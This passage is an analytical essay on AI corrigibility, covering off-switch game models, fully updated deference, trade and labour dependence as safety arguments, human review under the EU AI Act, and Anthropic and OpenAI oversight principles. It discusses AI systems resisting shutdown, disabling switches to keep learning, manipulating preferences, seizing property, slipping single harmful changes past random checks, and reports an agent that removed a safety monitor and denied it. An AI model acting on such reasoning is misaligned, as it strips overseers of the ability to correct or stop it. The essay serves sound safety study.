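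An explanation could still change Rob's mind, like the news of the professor's broken leg. If Alice says that the hotel closed last week, Rob should cancel the plan, but she doesn't need a veto to give Rob that information.

Neth also doubts that every AI would want to learn, because the theorem's assumptions about the reasoner may not hold. An AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Even an AI that maximises its expected result may do better by rejecting free information if it thinks it might update incorrectly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI may well doubt its own updating.

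These arguments show that there is no guarantee an AI will always defer, but they don't establish how often it would refuse. Misleading answers seem the more serious of the two problems in practice, because people often misreport their preferences and the table shows how few mistakes a confident AI can tolerate.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, someone wants an AI's help to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has code that works on only one of the two systems, and it knows which, but the person doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

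| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code now also runs on the old system, where the person would have refused it. The best arrangement therefore has the AI sometimes act without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

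Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss. The same is true if the other side can tell it everything they have observed. This weakens the argument that people should have a veto because of what they know about themselves. If a patient could tell the AI everything relevant about their wishes, the AI would lose nothing by deciding itself. It would have an informational reason to let the patient choose only if the patient knew something relevant that they couldn't put into words.

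Making people better informed doesn't reliably keep them in the loop either. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks about every piece of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average result improves from 1 to 1.33.

### When the AI's model is wrong

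So far the AI has had a correct model of what people might want. People need an off switch most when that model is wrong, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the AI's uncertainty may then fail to protect them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI pursues a human's goals while learning what they are.)

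In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and the AI doesn't know which kind of person it is helping. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 54 to the second group instead of −50. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of all cases, it does so with someone from the second group. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the AI can gain in the other cases.

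Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to do worse by shutting down. It is still unsure what the person wants, but every possibility it considers favours the same action. Like the hospital AI that would send a patient home whatever the doctor thought, it can't learn anything from the person that would change its decision.

Carey then forces the AI to shut down when told to. People can now get 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward makes even a properly working AI shut down, and a carefully balanced reward fails if the AI can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of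 the system were badly wrong, and that the AI would have no incentive to remove. The human veto would then depend on engineers getting that module right, rather than the AI's entire model of human wishes.

Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when their AI's model left out some of the things the human cared about. The AI obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features instead, the AI obeyed more than necessary but eventually did well. They suggest giving AI an overly complex model rather than an overly simple one. They also propose a test in which the AI obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model would have led it to do so. If not, the AI stays obedient.

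The test helped in their simulations, but Carey describes an AI that would pass it despite being unable to tell a good action from a bad one. This AI predicts the human's orders perfectly, concludes that its model is right, and then performs the bad action every time.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even to an AI that made no mistakes in learning from people. If an AI defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it could instead learn what they know and then pursue the goal without them. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

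*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, but doesn't know which. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI now knows that blue paperclips are wrong. If it could only shut down or guess between the other two, it might well shut down, since people would then pursue whichever one they wanted. But it can also resist, keep studying people until it knows the answer, and then make the right product itself, which it would judge better than shutting down or guessing.

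Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is the AI's only source of information about U in their model, and that with other sources, the AI might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the table, when σ is 2 and the human errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring gains the AI about 0.22. Learning U exactly by some other method, and acting only if it is positive, gains 0.40. The AI should therefore prefer to investigate for itself if doing so reduces its utility by less than 0.18 more than asking does.

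An AI may also have an incentive to resist shutdown before it has learned everything it needs. Yudkowsky argues that an AI which expects to learn the rest later can foresee that it will then want to act alone, and will protect itself now so that it can. Present uncertainty is therefore not enough to make an AI accept a shutdown.

If the AI learned people's wishes correctly, this might be harmless, since it would still do what they wanted. The danger comes from combining full updating with Carey's problem. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste, and then nothing they say can correct it.

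### Russell's replies

In an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell argued that an AI should begin with a weak prior (initial beliefs that leave many possibilities open) and become more confident only gradually. While it could still learn more, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It could become certain of something false about human wishes only if its designers had given the truth zero probability at the start.

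This is a good answer to the extreme form of the ice cream example, but a broad prior doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. In *If We Succeed*, Russell accepts the underlying point. If nothing can resolve an AI's uncertainty about its objective, the AI can replace the possible objectives with their average and act as if that were its known goal. He adds that it can't do this while more evidence is available.

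Remaining uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason to defer only if asking can resolve it. Suppose the AI's uncertainty about the operation has a standard deviation of 2, as in the first row of the table. Nearly all of it concerns how the patient will feel in ten years, which the patient doesn't know either. The patient can resolve only a part with a standard deviation of 0.5, such as how much they mind a long stay in hospital. Deferring to the patient then gains only 0.0042, as in the last row, even though the AI is as uncertain as in the first row.

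The uncertainty also has to be hard to resolve without asking. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives some support for this by proving that watching someone's choice can leave two possible goals impossible to tell apart, even if the person chooses perfectly. For example, a patient who takes tablets may hate needles or may have no preference between tablets and injections. If the AI initially considers these equally likely, and a patient with no preference picks at random, seeing the patient choose tablets raises the probability that they hate needles only to two-thirds. Asking would settle the matter, but the AI needs only the patient's answer, so it has a reason to consult the patient but not to give them a veto.

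Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the AI less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Companies would then face pressure to remove the extra uncertainty.

Russell also questioned whether resisting shutdown to keep observing would be the AI's best option. Observing is also an action, and if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the AI should let people decide whether to allow it. This argument works if the AI treats an attempt to switch it off as good evidence that it should stop. But an AI confident in its own reading of human wishes may treat the attempt as a mistake.

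Russell also replied that a small error in the AI's goal might not matter, because people would probably be far better off with an AI that gave them 99.9 per cent of what they could have had than with no AI. That seems right, but it suggests only that people wouldn't need to switch such an AI off, not that they could. Yudkowsky's concern is that every learning rule anyone now knows how to write down would leave an AI far from human values. According to the post that published the exchange, the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If it can, Yudkowsky's argument succeeds, and if it can't, Russell's does.

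### If preferences keep changing

If people's preferences keep changing, an AI could have a lasting reason to ask about them, since each change would create new uncertainty that people could resolve. Russell discusses such changes in *If We Succeed*, but mainly as a difficulty for his approach.

Suppose the AI learns that an operation is worth exactly 1 to a patient. That value then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 after one year, 1 after four years and 2 after sixteen. The gain from deferring to the patient is 0.0042 after one year, 0.083 after four and 0.40 after sixteen. If asking reduces the benefit by 0.05, the AI has no reason to ask again for nearly three years. Changing wishes therefore give the AI a reason to keep consulting people even after it has understood them perfectly, but only occasionally, and less often if it can predict the changes or observe them in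 other ways.

Because people's preferences can change, an AI could also manipulate them. Russell warns that it might gradually make them easier to satisfy. An AI that made patients' wishes simple and stable would have less need to ask about them. To rule this out, designers must decide whether to count the preferences a person has today or the ones they have after the AI has influenced them, and Russell treats that as an open question.

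### The AI must already have nearly the right goal

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out three principles for this kind of AI: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. The off-switch game assumes the first principle. An AI that wants only paperclips may be equally unsure what people want, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to let them switch it off. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning human values the easy step, because even an AI with the wrong goal would want to understand people to achieve that goal.

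Perhaps nobody knows how to build an AI that satisfies the first principle. Yudkowsky argued in the 2022 exchange that developers can't reliably train a deep-learning system to have even a goal as simple as making real paperclips, let alone the goal of satisfying human wishes. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

The off-switch model can also show how close the AI's goal has to be to the human's. Let the action be worth V to the AI and U to the human, with both normally distributed around 1 and equally uncertain. A perfect human stops the action whenever U is negative. The AI benefits from this only if V is negative on average in the same cases, which requires the correlation between U and V to exceed

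Φ(−1/σ) / (σφ(1/σ))

That limit is 0.44 when σ is 2, 0.66 when σ is 1, and 0.84 when σ is 0.5. As an AI becomes more confident that its plan is good, its goals must match people's more closely before it has a reason to let them stop it.

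## Other safety arguments that rely on humans being useful

An AI whose goals differ too much from people's for it to defer to them might still gain from keeping them alive and free. Besides supplying information, people can work, own property and run institutions, and several safety arguments rely on these other kinds of usefulness. Some of these kinds would give people more power than being a source of information does, because workers, for example, can go on strike.

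### Trade

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on comparative advantage. The party that gives up less of one good to produce another has the comparative advantage in the second good.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI and a group of people both want solar panels and inspections of power lines. In an hour, one of the AI's robots can make 20 panels or do ten inspections, and a person can make half a panel or do one inspection. The robot therefore gives up two panels for each inspection it does, while a person gives up only half a panel. If they trade at one panel per inspection, the AI can have a robot make panels for an hour, trade ten of them for ten inspections, and keep the other ten. If the robot had done the inspections itself, it would have made no panels. The people get ten panels for ten hours' work,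 twice as many as they could have made in that time.

However, people may not earn enough to live on. An inspection can't sell for more than two panels, because above that price the AI would do it itself. If the food, land and energy that support a person for each hour of work could instead produce three panels, an AI that controlled those resources would do better without the person. If people own the resources, they can live by selling or renting them, but then they depend on their property rather than on being useful.

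The AI might also take the property. Suppose people own things worth 1,000 panels to the AI, and seizing them would use up or destroy 400 panels' worth. If trade is worth 50 panels a year to the AI over the next 20 years, it gains 1,000 by trading and 600 by seizing, so it should trade. If the AI improves until trade is worth only 20 panels a year, it gains 400 by trading and should seize the property. A more capable AI would probably also lose less in seizing the property.

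People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is because people have no way to tell ants what they want. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes or finding leaks inside walls, and people can't get this work by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, less than a human cleaner charges. An AI, by contrast, could tell people what it wants. Even someone with no useful skills could accept payment to move out of the way, which might suit both sides better than a fight.

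Grace is right that being much weaker than someone doesn't make you useless to them. But communication makes threats possible as well as trade. People can't enslave ants, partly because ants wouldn't understand an order, but people have often forced other people to work. Grace accepts that people will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, though people may keep some niche uses for a while.

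In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people don't share, and warn that the resulting competition could become violent. They want the law to make trade more attractive than conflict by giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain basic claims for harm. In a summary for LawAI, they note that corporations and nation-states already have rights like these, and argue that the rights would reduce the risk from AI as they reduce conflict within economies and between countries.

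A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose humans and an AI each score 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one side attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 3 points for each side as long as both stay peaceful, peace is worth 6, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. An AI that can't own property or enforce a promise has little trade to lose, so contract rights could provide those extra points. But if trade becomes worth less than 2 points to the AI, it again has a reason to attack.

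Trade might last longer if there are many AIs that need property law among themselves. Seizing what people own could make every AI's property less secure, so the AIs might leave people's property alone even after human work stops being valuable. This is probably the best defence of the argument from trade, but it isn't very reassuring, because human societies have often protected property among their own members while taking it from outsiders. Rights for AIs could also make it harder to switch off or retrain a dangerous system. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) includes the question of whether AI rights and safety measures can coexist.

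### Machines that need human workers

AI systems still depend on people's physical work. They run on chips and electricity, and people mine the materials, build the factories and repair the power lines. An AI that killed everyone today would stop working once its equipment failed. This protects people from an AI with almost any goal, because the AI would need to keep running to achieve it.

Unlike advisers, the workers have some power over the AI, since they can refuse to work. But they would have to recognise the danger, which a deceptive AI could hide, and act together, which an AI that controlled people's food or money could prevent. The AI also doesn't need everyone. An industry that needs ten million workers gives an AI no reason to keep the other eight billion people, except those who feed, train and replace the workers.

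An AI stops depending on people when machines can maintain and reproduce their own industry, but the protection this dependence gives people could end sooner. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI's computers fail each year and it can't replace them. After ten years, it would still have about 35 per cent. If the AI expected the working computers to be enough to finish building an automated industry in that time, it could act against people while it still needed them to make new chips.

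Some people doubt that an AI could ever do without human labour, and it is fair to ask in detail how it would. Industry depends on many specialised suppliers, and a shortage of one small part can stop a factory, so there is good reason to expect an AI to need people for some time. But an AI could pay people to automate each step, or deceive them into doing it, and companies already have commercial reasons to automate.

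### Institutions that need people

People also have influence because governments and companies need them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if its leaders don't care about them. A company has similar reasons to please its workers and customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these reasons by replacing people in one role after another. People could gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under, even without a hostile AI or a single transformative advance.

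This argument depends on people being useful as a population, not as individual experts. A government may have no use for a particular citizen's opinion about a budget but still need millions of citizens to work. If AI companies came to pay most taxes and machines did the policing, the government would lose less by ignoring the public. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the danger, since their rulers depend less on taxpayers. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters kept control of the government. People can therefore keep formal power after they are no longer needed economically, if they already have it by then.

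*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and similar scenarios because they assume, openly or not, that AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because people who are losing jobs and influence may vote for restrictions, go on strike or stop buying from AI companies. But they would have to act while they still had enough influence to succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't present the outcome as inevitable either, and calls for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

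A different objection is that AI could help people keep their influence. Someone with an AI that served their interests could use it to read proposed laws, negotiate with employers and manage investments. This could work if people could trust these AIs and owned enough to bargain with. If a few companies controlled the AIs and owned nearly everything, good advice wouldn't help everyone else much.

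### Human review as a safeguard

Lawmakers often rely on people to check AI systems. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or border control, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust its output too much, override that output, and stop the system. The rule doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, but when a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

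Such rules need people to be useful as judges and veto holders. Reviewers stop being useful in these roles when they can no longer tell which outputs are wrong, or don't have time to look. The medical trials suggest that letting doctors overrule an AI can already reduce accuracy. The legal duty would still apply, so a reviewer could keep the power to stop a system without knowing when to use it.

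AI research may reach this point early. Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much of the work Claude led. Humans supervised Claude's work, so the figure doesn't mean that people had given up control of a quarter of the research.

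Researchers also seem to be losing some of their advantage in judgement. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did so in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The researchers' choices may still have been useful in many of the remaining cases, but only if someone could recognise those cases in advance.

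AI agents can also produce more work than people can check. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's software each day, and people can properly check 100 chosen at random. An agent that makes one harmful change has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. If it makes 20, the reviewers have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. Random checks are therefore good at revealing repeated harmful behaviour, but they would probably miss a single disastrous act. Another AI could pick out suspicious changes for people to examine, but it might miss the same things as the agents.

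A reviewer doesn't have to be a better researcher than the AI. Someone who couldn't have designed an experiment may still see from a log that an agent opened files it had no permission to read. This is the strongest argument for human review, and it favours checking how a system behaves over second-guessing its technical decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, alongside the company's measurements of AI-led research. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators may be no better than employees at spotting mistakes, but they have less reason to hide them.

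### Authority that doesn't depend on being useful

Accountability can be a good reason for people to keep authority over AI even when their input no longer improves its decisions. If an AI wrongly denies someone a pension, that person needs somebody who must explain the decision, correct it and pay compensation. The responsible official needs enough time and power to change the result, but doesn't have to be better than the AI at assessing pensions. An official who signs 500 decisions a day may only be there to take the blame. Rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose could weaken this reason, since an AI with its own property could pay compensation itself.

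Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Even if an AI could predict an election result perfectly, its prediction couldn't replace the vote, just as a prediction of a patient's choice can't replace consent. This reason supports giving authority to the people a decision affects, rather than to the company that built the AI. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* (Nossel) criticises the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour for lacking both enforceable rights and outside oversight. A company's veto might stop a dangerous model, but it wouldn't give the public any say.

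A veto can also protect people against an AI whose aims are wrong. Suppose human interference worsens an AI's results by 1 point per decision on average. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has harmful aims, and a veto would then prevent a loss of 500 points, the veto prevents an average loss of 5 points. That is more than the 1 point lost to interference, so people should keep the veto. If the AI becomes more capable, both the loss from interference and the loss that a veto prevents could grow.

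This protection still requires some human ability. If people would notice the danger and stop the AI only one time in ten, the veto is worth 0.5 points, less than the points lost by keeping it. People need to recognise when something is seriously wrong and have a switch that works, though they don't need to match the AI at its job. Protection against danger is people's reason for keeping the veto, so an AI with harmful aims has no reason to respect it.

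### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers can try to close that gap by training an AI to value human oversight for its own sake, which would give it a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on humans being useful. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to accept oversight, and each has published its reasons.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to give more weight to not undermining appropriate human oversight than to its other ethical values. Anthropic argues that current models may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or too little understanding of their situation, so people need to be able to correct or stop them. A model with flawed values can't protect people by following those values more carefully. Anthropic doesn't think safety is ultimately more important than ethics. It explains its reasons to Claude because it expects a model that understands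 them to behave better in new situations than one that only follows rules.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave, gives similar reasons but presents them as a fixed rule. The October 2026 version added a highest-priority principle on human oversight, which users and developers can't override. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the principle requires models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down. Models must not hide relevant information or obstruct human control of future models, but they may object through proper channels. The previous version already prohibited models from adopting avoiding shutdown as a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

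OpenAI also tells its models that their judgement may be wrong even when they are confident, so confidence doesn't free them from human control the way it frees the AI in the off-switch game.

The two companies differ more in how long their reasons would last. Anthropic says its priority on oversight applies to the current period of AI development, and its main reason for that priority would weaken if people could verify that a model had good values and sound judgement. OpenAI makes a similar argument from fallibility, but adds one from human agency. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company tells its models to help people think through a choice without treating a prediction of what they will decide as their decision. That reason would apply even if the prediction were perfect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* likewise treats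 benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models shouldn't pursue on their own initiative.

Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI relies mainly on rules for action, while Anthropic emphasises character. It isn't clear which approach would hold up better in a more capable model. A model might find a loophole in a rule, or a model with good character might reason that evading oversight is justified in one particular case. Anthropic ranks oversight above ethics to try to block that conclusion.

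### Whether training can make this last

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A week before the new version of the Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic warns that even if its current training methods work, they might fail on more capable models.

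Outsiders can't easily check how well training has worked. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence about how models behave and about what developers do to make them follow their published guidelines. Tests are also limited because a model may behave differently when it thinks nobody can stop it. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by telling its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a test. But a model that has learned to behave well only during tests could ignore that instruction.

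Theoretical work hasn't solved the problem either. Max Harms, who runs a fund for research on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), gave his largest named award, $14,000, to Rubi Hudson's work on constructing goals that accept updates. Harms calls it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but doesn't consider any of that year's publications a huge leap (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026).

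The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with very alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers don't have to give an AI perfect human values before using it. They could have sufficiently safe AIs help make the next generation safe, and repeat the process. The plan depends on each generation being trustworthy while it works on the next, so a hidden fault in one could spread to later ones.

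On this view, AI's need for humans could help even if it is temporary. Suppose AI will need human workers for another ten years. If researchers learn within eight years how to instil a lasting respect for oversight, the dependence will have protected people for long enough. If that takes fifteen years, it won't have, though the ten years may still help researchers find warning signs or agree on limits. An AI with harmful aims could also cooperate until it no longer needed humans, so a decade without conflict wouldn't prove that it was safe.

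The time is also valuable only if people use it well. A company that automates its factories and research to save money shortens the period in which AI depends on people, and the AI labour that could speed up safety research can also speed up the development of more capable models. Competing companies have strong reasons to do both, so people may need laws or agreements to preserve this time.
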